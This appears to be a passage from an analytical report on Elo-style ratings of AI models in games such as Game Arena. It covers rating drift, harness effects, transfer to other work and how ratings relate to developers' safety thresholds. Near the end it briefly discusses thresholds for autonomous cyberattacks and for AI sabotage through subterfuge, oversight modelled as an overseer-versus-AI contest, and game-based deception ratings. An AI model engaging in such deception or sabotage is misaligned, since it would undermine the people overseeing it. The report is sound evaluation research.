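The stretching of rating gaps can be worse when all the opponents are versions of the same program. Suppose a developer makes program V1 search one move further ahead and calls the new version V2. Both evaluate positions in the same way, so V2 finds nearly everything V1 finds and a little more. V2 wins 76% of their games, which gives it a lead of 200 points. Against X, a program from another team that evaluates positions differently, V1 scores 50% and V2 scores 60%, a difference of only 70 points.

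After five such upgrades, self-play ratings would rise by 1,000 points, compared with 350 against X. Adding X to the pool reduces this discrepancy a little. If V1, V2 and X play each other equally often, a joint fit puts V2 about 150 points above V1. Adding more outsiders like X would bring that gap closer to 70.

Early builders of chess machines relied on self-play because they had few games against people. Ken Thompson played his program Belle against itself at different search depths and found a gain of about 200 points for each extra half-move, although a follow-up experiment found smaller gains beyond depth seven. Regan describes a later dispute over projections of ratings from search depth. In 1990, after extensive self-play experiments, Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded that these projections had repeatedly been too high. The team behind the rival machine Deep Thought projected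 a rating of 3400 for a version that searched 14 or 15 half-moves deep.

Its successor, Deep Blue, beat Kasparov in 1997. Regan used the quality of its moves in that match to estimate its rating at 2850, give or take 190, far below the projected 3400. Deep Blue also seems to have searched slightly less deeply than the projection assumed, so the match was not an exact test. But Berliner's group was also wrong to doubt that deeper search without more chess knowledge would reach world championship level in the foreseeable future. Deeper search did keep making programs stronger, as the self-play experiments had indicated, but by less than those experiments had suggested.

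DeepMind included earlier versions' matches against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when it calculated ratings for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), self-play would otherwise have made the ratings unrealistically high. The version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, a later version called Master 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. The 327-point gap between the last two predicts a score of 87%, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of their 100 games, so the scale worked well within this family of programs. But the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Zero and the version that beat Lee Sedol rest entirely on games between programs, so they show little about how much better AlphaGo Zero would do than its predecessors against a different kind of opponent.

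Ratings can hide a weakness that no opponent in the pool exploits. If the successive versions of KataGo from the nine rounds of defensive training had been rated only against each other and their usual attackers, their ratings would have risen steadily, despite a weakness that a separately trained adversary exploited.

### Game Arena grows from 23 to 39 models

Language models on Game Arena come from several companies, so the pool is more varied than one made up of versions of a single program. The pool grew during 2026, which tested how well the ratings kept their meaning. The first combined release covered 23 models. By November, 16 more had joined in six waves, and eight of the original 23 had new harnesses. The other 15 were unchanged. Plomecka and colleagues fixed the average rating of those 15 at 165.49 and fitted all the ratings under that constraint. The table shows eight of the original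 23 models.

| Model | Harness | Rating among 23 | Rating among 39 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | same | 310.6 | 283.6 | −27.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | same | 247.0 | 248.2 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | same | 243.3 | 221.8 | −21.5 |
| o3 | same | 151.8 | 164.5 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | same | 62.2 | 81.4 | +19.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | new | 45.6 | 146.9 | +101.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | new | 0.0 | 94.9 | +94.9 |
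| Grok 4.3 | new | 60.3 | 80.9 | +20.6 |

Only two of the 105 pairs among the 15 unchanged models swapped order. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed GPT-5.6 Sol, and o3 passed Grok 4.5. This is strong evidence that a ranking can stay stable as the pool grows.

The ratings themselves were less stable. GPT-5.5 lost 27 points even though the model hadn't changed, and its 95% intervals before and after don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Most of the other strong models among the 15 also fell, while most of the weak ones rose. The average gap between the top five and the bottom five shrank from 158 points to 139. Holding the average rating fixed could not prevent this, because the gaps between ratings can still change.

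Plomecka and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but their simulation of models re-entering the pool with a larger share of close contests shows how the choice of opponents can have this effect. Across all 39 models, the rating after re-entry was roughly

new rating = 0.76 × old rating + 44

A model rated 400 would return at about 348, and one rated 100 at about 120. When the researchers replaced the random results with each model's expected scores, no final rating changed by more than 2.5 points. The shift towards the middle therefore came almost entirely from which models played each other. The same shift could have affected GPT-5.5's rating as stronger rivals arrived and gave it more close games.

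Comparing ratings from different releases can therefore mislead. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 424 is 113 points above GPT-5.5's rating in the first release, but 140 points above GPT-5.5's when both ratings come from the same fit. Using the 113-point gap would understate the progress since GPT-5.5.

The choice of anchor matters even more. The first release gave its weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a rating of 0. If the organisers had kept setting the weakest model to 0, GPT-6 Luna would have become the anchor, and GPT-5.5 would have dropped from 311 to 206. Most of that drop would have come from the new harness that moved Sonnet 4.5 out of last place.

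The group of 15 is also losing its direct links to the newest models. In early October the organisers retired three of its members, o3, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.20 Reasoning, none of which had played Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.2. Only the other 12 link the group directly to those two models. Twelve is still plenty, but the number will shrink as companies withdraw old models.

### What a new harness can do

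All eight models given new harnesses (the software around the model) gained rating points, 66 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 101, which corresponds to an expected score of 64% against the same model in its old harness. Claude Opus 4.8 is 31 points above Opus 4.6 on the November list. A new harness can therefore raise a rating more than replacing the model with one two versions newer.

Growth of the pool explains some of these changes, but probably not much, because no unchanged model rose by more than 19 points. Grok 4.3 gained 21, only slightly more, so its new harness may have contributed little. The effect also varied between models, which altered the ranking. When Plomecka and colleagues compared all 23 original models by name, 34 of 253 pairs had swapped places and one model had moved eight positions.

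A rating describes a model and its harness together, and it is hard to say which harness gives the right rating. A model that loses because the harness presents the board badly or misreads its moves hasn't been outplayed, so a better harness may measure its ability more accurately. But developers can also improve a harness until it does some of the model's work. A gain of 100 points therefore doesn't show that the model improved unless the harness stayed the same.

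### Choosing which versions to enter

Developers can influence a rating before the first public game by testing several versions of a model and entering the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, where people judge the contests, in the months before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, which could help them train models to suit its visitors' questions and tastes.

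Testing many versions can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and each one's measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest-rated one will appear about 20 points better than it is, on average. If the versions really differ, the winner may also suit the voters better, and that advantage will last.

The organisers disputed some of the figures and said they list only the model a company releases to the public, not the best score from its private tests. They also argued that testing more versions and picking a better one isn't cheating. This is a fair answer to the problem of luck if enough new votes follow the release. If the public model starts with 20 points from luck and then collects nine new votes for each one it already had, only about 2 of those points remain. But the organisers didn't address what a lasting advantage means. A model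 chosen from 27 because voters like its style has earned its rating on the site, but it may be no more capable than the other 26.

Game Arena gives developers less scope to please a judge, since the rules decide who wins. They could still test several versions privately and enter the best one, because the games and harnesses are public. Lucky results in those trials would not count towards the official rating, but a version that happened to be good at these ten games would keep its advantage. The organisers would have no way of knowing how many other versions the developer had discarded.

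### Keeping the scale steady

The most direct way to protect ratings against drift is to use reference agents that never change. The chess engine list SCCT, for example, fixes Stockfish 11's rating at 3550. Using several reference agents is safer than using one. If Game Arena had used only GPT-5.5 and held it at 310.6, every other rating in November would have been 27 points higher. If it had used only GPT-5.4 mini, they would have been 19 points lower. Reference agents must also remain available, which favours programs and open-weight models that the organisers can store themselves. A company can withdraw a model it hosts, or change it under the same name, as may have happened with GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena. In games where a perfect player exists, that player is the best reference.

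Reference agents are useful only if new models keep playing them. A scheduler that favours close contests will tend to stop scheduling these games early on, once their results are no longer in doubt. Organisers could give every new model the same small quota of them, spread over opponents of different strengths. This would cost more but would limit the pull towards the middle that Plomecka and colleagues found.

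Refitting ratings to all the games together puts old and new models on one scale and avoids the loss of rating points from the pool that troubled FIDE. However, it also changes ratings that have already been published. To handle this, organisers can date each release, keep the old ones, and recompute past models' ratings whenever they graph progress.

Harnesses need version numbers too. Game Arena already treats a model with a new harness as a new competitor, but its current ratings leave out the games that the eight models played with their old harnesses. Keeping a few old versions in the pool for a while would let the same model compete against itself with the old and new harnesses, which would measure the harness's effect with the model held constant.

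## Whether strength in games carries over to other games and other work

A rating scale could stay steady and still measure only one narrow skill. Stockfish plays chess better than any language model and would easily top Game Arena's chess list, but it can't play checkers or answer a question, so its rating would not show general capability. A language model's chess rating is better evidence of general capability only if the skills behind it also help in other games or other work, which researchers can check.

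### First in six games, last in one

Plomecka and colleagues also rated the models separately in each of Game Arena's ten games, setting the lowest-rated model in each game at 0. The top model's rating in each game is therefore the gap between the highest and lowest ratings.

| Game | Leader | Points from first to last | Leader's expected score against the last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 | 99.99% |
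| Checkers | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,375 | 99.96% |
| Lines of Action | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,274 | 99.93% |
| Four in a Row | Gemini 4 Carbon | 995 | 99.7% |
| Dots and Boxes | Claude Fable 5.2 | 907 | 99.5% |
| Word Association | Gemini 4 Carbon | 706 | 98% |
| Dark Hex | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 544 | 96% |
| Coin Game | GPT-5.5 | 514 | 95% |
| Poker | GPT-6 Astra | 439 | 93% |
| Bargaining | Gemini 4 Carbon | 317 | 86% |

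Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader of the combined list, comes first in six of the nine games it played and second in Dark Hex and the Coin Game. In Dots and Boxes, where players take turns drawing lines on a grid and score by completing squares, it comes last of 39, with an expected score of about half a percent against Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error overlap for the bottom few models, so Carbon may not be the worst, but it is far below the middle. The study does not explain this result. Carbon used about 46,000 tokens (word fragments) per turn in Dots and Boxes, nearly three times as many as in chess.

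One would not have predicted this result from the skills that the games seem to require. The researchers rated Dots and Boxes 4.0 out of 5 for each of planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and Lines of Action 4.7 for each. Carbon leads by 157 points in Lines of Action.

The table also shows that the size of a rating point differs between games. A lead of 200 points is an eighth of the range in chess and nearly two thirds of it in Bargaining. Ratings measure how reliably the better player wins, which depends on luck, draws and match length as well as skill. Suppose one model wins 60% of its 100-hand poker matches against another, which gives it a lead of 70 points. If the luck in each hand is independent, the same model would win about 79% of 1,000-hand matches, and its lead would grow to about 230 points without any improvement in its play.

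Giving every game the same total weight in the combined list doesn't fully remove this difference. A model can still gain more by winning nearly all its chess games than by winning 60% of its bargaining episodes.

### How well one game predicts another

Because points differ so much between games, it is simpler to compare rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two games put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n models and no ties, the formula is

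ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two games. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash is 6th in chess and 23rd in checkers, so d is 17 and d² is 289. Claude Opus 5 is 26th in chess and 6th in checkers, which adds 400. The sum over all 39 models is 3,332, so the correlation is 1 − 19,992/59,280, or 0.66. The same calculation with the published ratings gives the other values below.

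| Pair of games | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row and Lines of Action | 39 | 0.81 |
| Chess and checkers | 39 | 0.66 |
| Chess and Lines of Action | 39 | 0.63 |
| Chess and Bargaining | 39 | 0.62 |
| Chess and Dots and Boxes | 39 | 0.43 |
| Poker and Bargaining | 28 | 0.39 |
| Chess and poker | 28 | 0.34 |

A correlation of 0.66 means that if one of two models is better at chess, it is also better at checkers roughly three times in four. At 0.34, the model that is better at one game is also better at the other a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All seven correlations are positive, so the games seem to have something in common, but a rating in one game only weakly predicts a rating in some of the others.

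The differences between these correlations are uncertain. With 39 models, the 95% interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.43 to 0.81, and the interval for the correlation between chess and poker includes zero. Many of the models are also closely related, so they provide less evidence than 39 independent systems would. Removing a single model, Carbon, raises the correlation between chess and Dots and Boxes from 0.43 to 0.55.

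Chess ratings predict Bargaining ratings about as well as they predict checkers ratings, which is surprising if shared skills explain the correlations. Poker and Bargaining should then correlate strongly, since the researchers rated both above 4 for reasoning about hidden information and about other players. Yet their correlation is only 0.39, compared with 0.50 for chess and Bargaining among the same 28 models. Noise may be part of the explanation, because most models' ratings fall within a narrow range in both poker and Bargaining, where luck has more influence on the order.

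The developer matters as well. All eight Gemini models are in the top twelve at chess, and the bottom four are all Claude models. In Dots and Boxes, however, six of the top ten are Claude models. A decent guess about a model's chess rank is therefore possible from its developer alone, but the same guess would often be wrong for another board game.

### Two models with the same overall rating

In Game Arena's first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal combined ratings, although Opus 5 was much better at four board games and Sol was much better at chess. On the November lists, Opus 5 is 284 points ahead of Sol in checkers and 442 points behind in chess. Any two models with equal combined ratings must have differences that roughly cancel out, so this pair doesn't prove that such specialisation is typical. But it does show that a combined rating may be of little use to someone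 who cares about one kind of task.

The models also differed in how much they reasoned, and the one that reasoned longer usually won. Opus 5 used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol in the four board games it won. In poker and Bargaining, Sol used more than twice as many as Opus 5 and won more episodes. The model that reasoned longer also won in Dark Hex. The two tied in the Coin Game despite a threefold difference in reasoning, and Sol won every chess game although they used similar amounts.

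These figures raise the possibility that a rating partly reflects how much effort a model puts into a game, though they don't show that longer reasoning caused the wins. If effort does affect ratings, a model's rank in one game might not carry over to another even if its underlying ability did.

### Games and tests of other work

Chess ratings and coding scores seem to rise together. *LLM CHESS* compared its ratings with results on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.69. The reported p-value of 0.089 implies a sample of only seven models. The 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.95, so the true relationship could be very strong or absent.

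Even a well-measured correlation between chess and programming would not show that they draw on the same skills, because larger and newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen models on 303 short single-player games, and the newer model, with 27 billion parameters, did better than the 4-billion-parameter one in 270 of them. If chess and coding scores each had a correlation of 0.8 with a model's overall scale and no other connection, they would still have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. A better test would compare models of similar size and age, or study how their chess and coding scores change separately.

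The cause of the correlation may not matter for ranking models. If chess strength and coding ability both increase with scale, a chess rating predicts coding ability among ordinary language models. The prediction fails for a model trained specifically for chess, as it does for Stockfish.

A correlation also doesn't measure how well models perform. The best model in *LLM CHESS* had a rating of 758, not far above the average online player, when language models could already beat most people in coding competitions. The comparison shows that a human-equivalent rating in one activity doesn't transfer to another, although a person with the same coding results wouldn't necessarily play good chess either.

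Ratings from comparisons between models can agree closely with fixed tests if both cover the same kind of work. In *League of LLMs* (2025), models evaluated each other on mathematics and programming instead of playing games. Their programming ranking had a rank correlation of 0.93 with LiveCodeBench and 0.81 with HumanEval, both coding tests. For mathematics, the correlations with two fixed tests were 0.74 and 0.71. So the weak links between some game ratings and other abilities probably come from what the games test, not simply from the ratings being relative.

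Game Arena sometimes ranks models very differently from the general measures described earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 is well ahead of o3 on both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons, but o3 is 18 points ahead of Opus 4.6 on Game Arena's combined list and 881 points ahead in chess, even with Opus 4.6's improved harness. One pair of models can't show how well the measures correlate, and Opus 4.6 may well be unusual. But anyone who used chess ratings to choose between these two models for a long software task would probably choose the wrong one.

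### Following unfamiliar rules

General game playing is an older research field that tries to avoid specialists like Stockfish. A program receives the rules of a game in a formal language just before play, so its developers can't prepare for that game. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) used 35 such games to test whether language models can follow rules correctly. It did not measure whether the models play well.

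The researchers gave four models the formal rules of 35 games and set them four tasks. The table shows how often the models' answers were completely correct, averaged over the games.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the position after one move | 96% | 84% | 81% | 31% |
| List every legal move | 84% | 69% | 71% | 14% |
| Work out the position after five given moves | 73% | 59% | 39% | 13% |
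| Choose five legal moves and give the final position | 65% | 47% | 35% | 10% |

The models' ranking hardly changes from task to task, as one would expect if it reflected a general ability, but results in single games are less consistent. In battlebrushes, Pro gave the right position after five moves only 30% of the time, while the weaker Flash model was always right. Świechowski and colleagues report that Pro identified the relevant facts in that game but repeatedly wrote them in the wrong syntax. The same kind of error could lose games if the harness expects an exact format.

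The models may also have recognised some games from their training data. To check this, Świechowski and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in the rules, such as "capture", with random strings, unrelated words or labels such as "term1". On the five-move task, Pro's accuracy fell from 73% to between 52% and 64%. GPT-OSS fell from 39% to 8% or less, so much of its apparent ability to follow rules depended on familiar words. The researchers call the overall decline mild, which is fair for Pro but not for GPT-OSS.

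The features that make a game hard also differ between models. Pro's accuracy fell most with the depth of the rules, or how many rules depend on other rules (a correlation of −0.53 across the 35 games). Flash's accuracy fell more with the total number of rules (−0.60). The gap between the two models might therefore look larger in a suite of games with many shallow rules than in one with fewer but deeply nested rules.

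Strength sometimes doesn't carry over even to the same game in a different format. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the survival game Craftax in three formats. It earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with a grid of text symbols, 3.7% with images, and 0.3% with the game's original text descriptions. Each average comes from only five episodes, but the difference is large.

Results from the browser games of Ying and colleagues suggest that combining abilities is harder for models than using each one alone. Models usually came close to typical human scores only in games that made high demands on a single ability, such as memory or planning. Scores dropped sharply as games made high demands on more abilities. This isn't a clean test, because games that need several abilities may simply be harder overall, but it is a reason to doubt that a model that does well on several simple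 games would also do well on a complicated one.

### Writing programs that compete

Another kind of contest looks much more like ordinary software work. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote programs that played games for them. Before each round, a model could take up to 30 steps to edit its program. The programs then competed, and the models received the logs to use in their next revision. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds in six games, including no-limit poker, a tank battle and Core War, in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer.

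Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating, 1389, followed by GPT-5 with 1360 and o3 with 1343. Sonnet 4.5 led Core War by 293 points but came fourth in poker, while GPT-5 mini was last in Core War and second in poker. The rank correlation between these two games is 0.19, even though the models did the same kind of work in both, editing code. Rankings in other pairs of games correlate more strongly, such as the snake game BattleSnake and the strategy game Halite at 0.67. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only eight models, and they are probably lower than they would be for a more varied group, because all eight were chosen for being good at coding.

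Three of these models also play poker directly on Game Arena, which allows a small check on whether models that program a game well also play it well. GPT-5 mini was rated about 150 points above o3 and 180 above Sonnet 4.5 as a programmer, but it is about 125 points below o3 and 105 below Sonnet 4.5 as a player. The harnesses and opponents differ, and three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if skill carried over directly.

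Yang and colleagues looked at how the models worked and concluded that differences in performance came from strategy and code quality, not trouble with the tools. More than 85% of the models' commands ran successfully, but most models rarely based their edits on evidence in the logs. o3 came third even though almost 80% of its rounds included changes that neither its analysis nor its tests supported, so a model could earn a good rating in this pool with working habits that would worry a software team.

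Recovering from a loss also seemed difficult. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to adapt. But part of the drop must come from selection, since a model is more likely to lose to a strong opponent, which it then faces again.

The models were far behind the best human programmers. Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against one expert's program, and no model reached the top of a ladder of 58 human-written programs in one game or 264 in another. Ranking first in the pool of models did not indicate how large this gap was. These were 2025 models, so the gap may have closed since.

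### What else improves after training on games

Correlations between existing models can't separate the effect of game skill from that of scale, but training experiments can, because they start with one model and change only what it practices. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 games. Its average score in new rounds of those games rose from 0.01 to 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. They used the same method to train other versions on 100 mathematics problems and on 100 coding problems, then gave all the versions three attempts at each of 3,100 puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym.

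| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Coding problems | 59.0% |
| Mathematics problems | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Training on games improved accuracy on the puzzles by 7.4 percentage points, which is good evidence that some ability carried over. Some of the puzzles are games, but the game-trained version also did best on algebra and graph problems. Its 1.2-point lead over the mathematics-trained version is much less certain. The 95% interval, from 0.4 to 2.0 points, accounts for the choice of puzzles but not for variation between training runs. The game-trained version may also have had more varied practice, because the games could generate new starting positions while the mathematics set had only 100 problems.

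The benefit was limited, with inconclusive changes on MathArena, which uses competition mathematics, and SWE-bench, which uses real software problems. The puzzles in Reasoning Gym are short and have answers a program can check, so they are more like the training games than most professional work is.

*Play to Generalize* (2025) also found that using simple visual games to train models that can process images improved their visual reasoning. Training on two games together helped more than training on either one alone. That result supports the idea behind suites like Game Arena, that a skill useful in several games is more likely to be general.

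*SPIRAL* (2025) trained models through self-play in zero-sum games and then tested them on mathematics and graduate-level science questions. *STRATAGEM* (2026) argues that self-play usually rewards only winning, so it reinforces tricks that work in one game as much as reasoning that would help elsewhere. Its method also rewards reasoning that looks abstract and reasoning that develops during the game. The paper reports substantial gains in mathematics, general reasoning and coding, with the largest in competition mathematics. If getting the most transfer requires this extra reward, winning alone is an imperfect sign of general improvement.

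Training the small Qwen model on 100 games raised its score on those games by 0.31. Replacing it with the larger, newer model raised the average score over all 303 games by 0.44. The two sets of games differ, but judged by game scores alone, the improvements look similar in size. The larger model is presumably also better at a wide range of other work, whereas the trained model showed no clear gain on real software problems. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of improvement produced a higher game rating.

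## Whether a relative rating can show that a safety threshold has been crossed

The difference between getting better at games and getting better at other work matters most when a rating informs a safety decision. The leading AI developers have promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it could help cause severe harm. If a rating could show that a model had reached such a threshold, it would be evidence that is easy to obtain.

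### How developers word their thresholds

Most thresholds describe something an AI can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets one threshold at AI that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches a separate threshold, for novel weapons of this kind, when a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so it doesn't rise when newer models come out.

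OpenAI has two levels for each type of risk. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open up unprecedented new routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI relied on test results and expert assessments when it first warned that it could not rule out this level.

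Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. One in the September 2025 version concerns AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

None of these definitions mentions rank. Whether a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known weapons depends on how much it can help a science graduate, whatever its place on a leaderboard. The tests don't depend on rank either. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an assessment in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model. The result is the increase in their success rate when they have access, which doesn't depend on how other models perform.

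The definitions leave much to judgement, though. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Ratings could therefore still count as evidence, even if no threshold refers to them.

### When every agent improves at once

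Suppose the agents in a pool have true ratings R1, R2 and so on, and over a year every agent improves by the same amount d. The chance that agent i beats agent j depends only on the gap between them:

(Ri + d) − (Rj + d) = Ri − Rj

Agents can cross a safety threshold without any change in their relative ratings. Suppose every agent in a pool improves by the equivalent of 400 rating points over a year. Each pair gets the same results as before, so a fit to the new games gives the same ratings, whether the organisers hold one agent's rating fixed or the average of the pool. A dangerous task can be treated, as in item response theory, as an opponent that never improves, with a difficulty of D on the same scale. If the best agent starts 200 points below D, it succeeds at the task 24% of the time. After the improvement, it is 200 points above D and succeeds 76% of the time, which takes it past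 a threshold of 50%.

Real progress is never this even, and old models usually stay in the pool for a while, so newer ones climb above them. This is why Game Arena's list showed a lot of progress in 2026. The ratings again understate progress as organisers retire old models, or if the model that anchors the scale gets a better harness. Anyone who looks only at the gaps between current models, such as a regulator checking how far ahead the leader is, cannot see the progress those models share.

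The opposite error is possible too, since training a model on the rated games can raise its rating without bringing it any closer to D.

### Tying a rating to a threshold

A relative rating can show that an agent has crossed a safety threshold only if the pool includes reference agents whose ability at the dangerous task evaluators have measured directly. These agents and enough of the other opponents have to stay in the pool unchanged. Evaluators also have to test how success at the task rises with the rating.

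Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted models' Chatbot Arena ratings from their release dates, then used those ratings to predict scores on SWE-Bench (software bugs), Cybench (hacking exercises) and RE-Bench (AI research tasks). Chatbot Arena's ratings come from votes rather than games, but they are also relative.

In an invented example, evaluators use task results to link ratings to a safety threshold of 50% success on a set of hacking tasks. One reference agent, rated 1000, completes 4 of 40 tasks, and another, rated 1200, completes 10 of 40. Their odds of success are 1 to 9 and 1 to 3, so the odds triple over 200 points. If they triple again over the next 200, an agent rated 1400 has even odds, which puts it exactly at the threshold.

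| Rating of a new agent | Predicted success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 16% | 9–27% |
| 1400 | 50% | 15–85% |
| 1600 | 75% | 13–98% |

The estimate at 1100 is usable because the agent falls between the two references. At 1600, the evaluators know almost nothing. The intervals also account only for chance variation in the 80 attempts, and they assume that each further 200 points triples the odds.

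That assumption is the bigger risk. If the odds grow by half for every 200 points above 1200, an agent reaches the threshold at a rating of about 1740. If they grow sixfold, it reaches the threshold at about 1320, and evaluators would wrongly believe that agents rated between 1320 and 1400 are safe. More games would not help, because the error is in the assumed link between rating and odds, not in the ratings.

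Evaluators can fix most of this by finding a reference agent above the threshold, which requires testing at least one dangerous agent directly. Until then, they can leave a margin by running the full tests on every agent rated above, say, 1250. It is hard to say how large the margin should be. Anthropic's policy once included a sixfold safety buffer, but in 2024 the company replaced it with informal estimates because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise figure.

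The link between rating and general capability also has to hold for the agent in question, not just on average. It would fail for a specialist like Stockfish, which only plays chess. Beating a single unchanging opponent isn't enough either, because the agent may have found a weakness particular to that opponent, as the adversary that beat KataGo did. A rating is therefore more useful for deciding to test a model than for deciding to skip the test.

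### Thresholds that are comparisons

Some dangers depend on how strong an agent is relative to its opponent. A cyberattack, for example, succeeds or fails against a particular defence. Suppose an attacking agent breaks into 20% of the systems it tries, and then attackers and defenders both improve by 200 points. The attacker still succeeds 20% of the time, and the unchanged gap correctly shows that the risk is unchanged. The equal-improvement argument, which elsewhere counts against ratings, supports them here.

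A relative rating can show that a safety threshold has been crossed only if the defenders in the rating pool resemble those outside it. The same attacker would now succeed 44% of the time against systems that nobody has updated. OpenAI's Critical level refers to many "well-protected systems", and what counts as well protected will presumably change as defenders get better tools. Researchers have also modelled AI oversight as a contest between an overseer and the system it watches, and there too the gap between the two ratings matters more than either rating alone.

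Similarly, persuasion depends on the listener. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes OpenAI's earlier Critical threshold for persuasion as content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief they would normally have good reason to resist. OpenAI has since removed persuasion from the framework and handles it through measures such as rules for its models and limits on political campaigning. thezvi finds the argument for this change entirely unconvincing, and reports that o3's evaluation of the change included a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category. By contrast, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

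A contest between AI and human persuaders over the same audience would produce a meaningful rating, with professional campaigners as the reference agents. But a model could win that contest and still fall far short of OpenAI's old threshold, which was the ability to convince almost anyone. For example, the model would be well ahead if it changed 10% of minds and the campaigners changed 5%.

The clearest relative threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, which puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". That category depends largely on high-impact capabilities, defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A well-made rating list comes close to providing the comparison this definition requires. But the definition doesn't require any specific ability, and a model that would once have met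 it may no longer do so as the best models improve.

In practice, the comparison is mostly unnecessary, because the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a fixed number that doesn't depend on other models. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and a low place on a broad leaderboard might support that argument.

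Anthropic's policy also has a condition that depends on rank. If the company has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Ratings could help to show a lead over models that rivals have released, but they wouldn't cover unreleased models, which would matter just as much.

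### A threshold set by the pace of progress

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. It can meet an absolute test, which requires that models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. It can also meet a test that compares progress with the past. This requires that Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, and that the automation of research is a plausible main cause.

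Anthropic uses "double" to mean two years' progress in one. If algorithms and hardware together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate gives an 81-fold gain. An Elo scale suits this measurement in principle because it is logarithmic. On Jones's Hex boards, where ten times the compute added about 500 points, a ninefold gain adds 477 points and an 81-fold gain adds 954.

Ratings can show that progress has sped up only if a point keeps the same value from year to year. Lists of closely related programs tend to stretch, so the same improvement can earn more points than it once did, and the pace can seem to double when it has not. Even an accurate measure of pace would not identify the cause. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its capabilities index, nearly a doubling, to April 2024, but it links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, not to AI taking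 over research.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the decision on its speed of progress and the models it expects to build, not on the performance of its existing models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. A rating comes from games that existing models have already played, so it could not by itself have settled a question about future models.

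### Deception ratings from Among Us

Researchers have already used games to rate deception, an ability relevant to safety. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI with wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for subterfuge, enough that it could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. Kelly presented Game Arena's Werewolf as a safe way to study such skills, and a similar game has its own deception rating.

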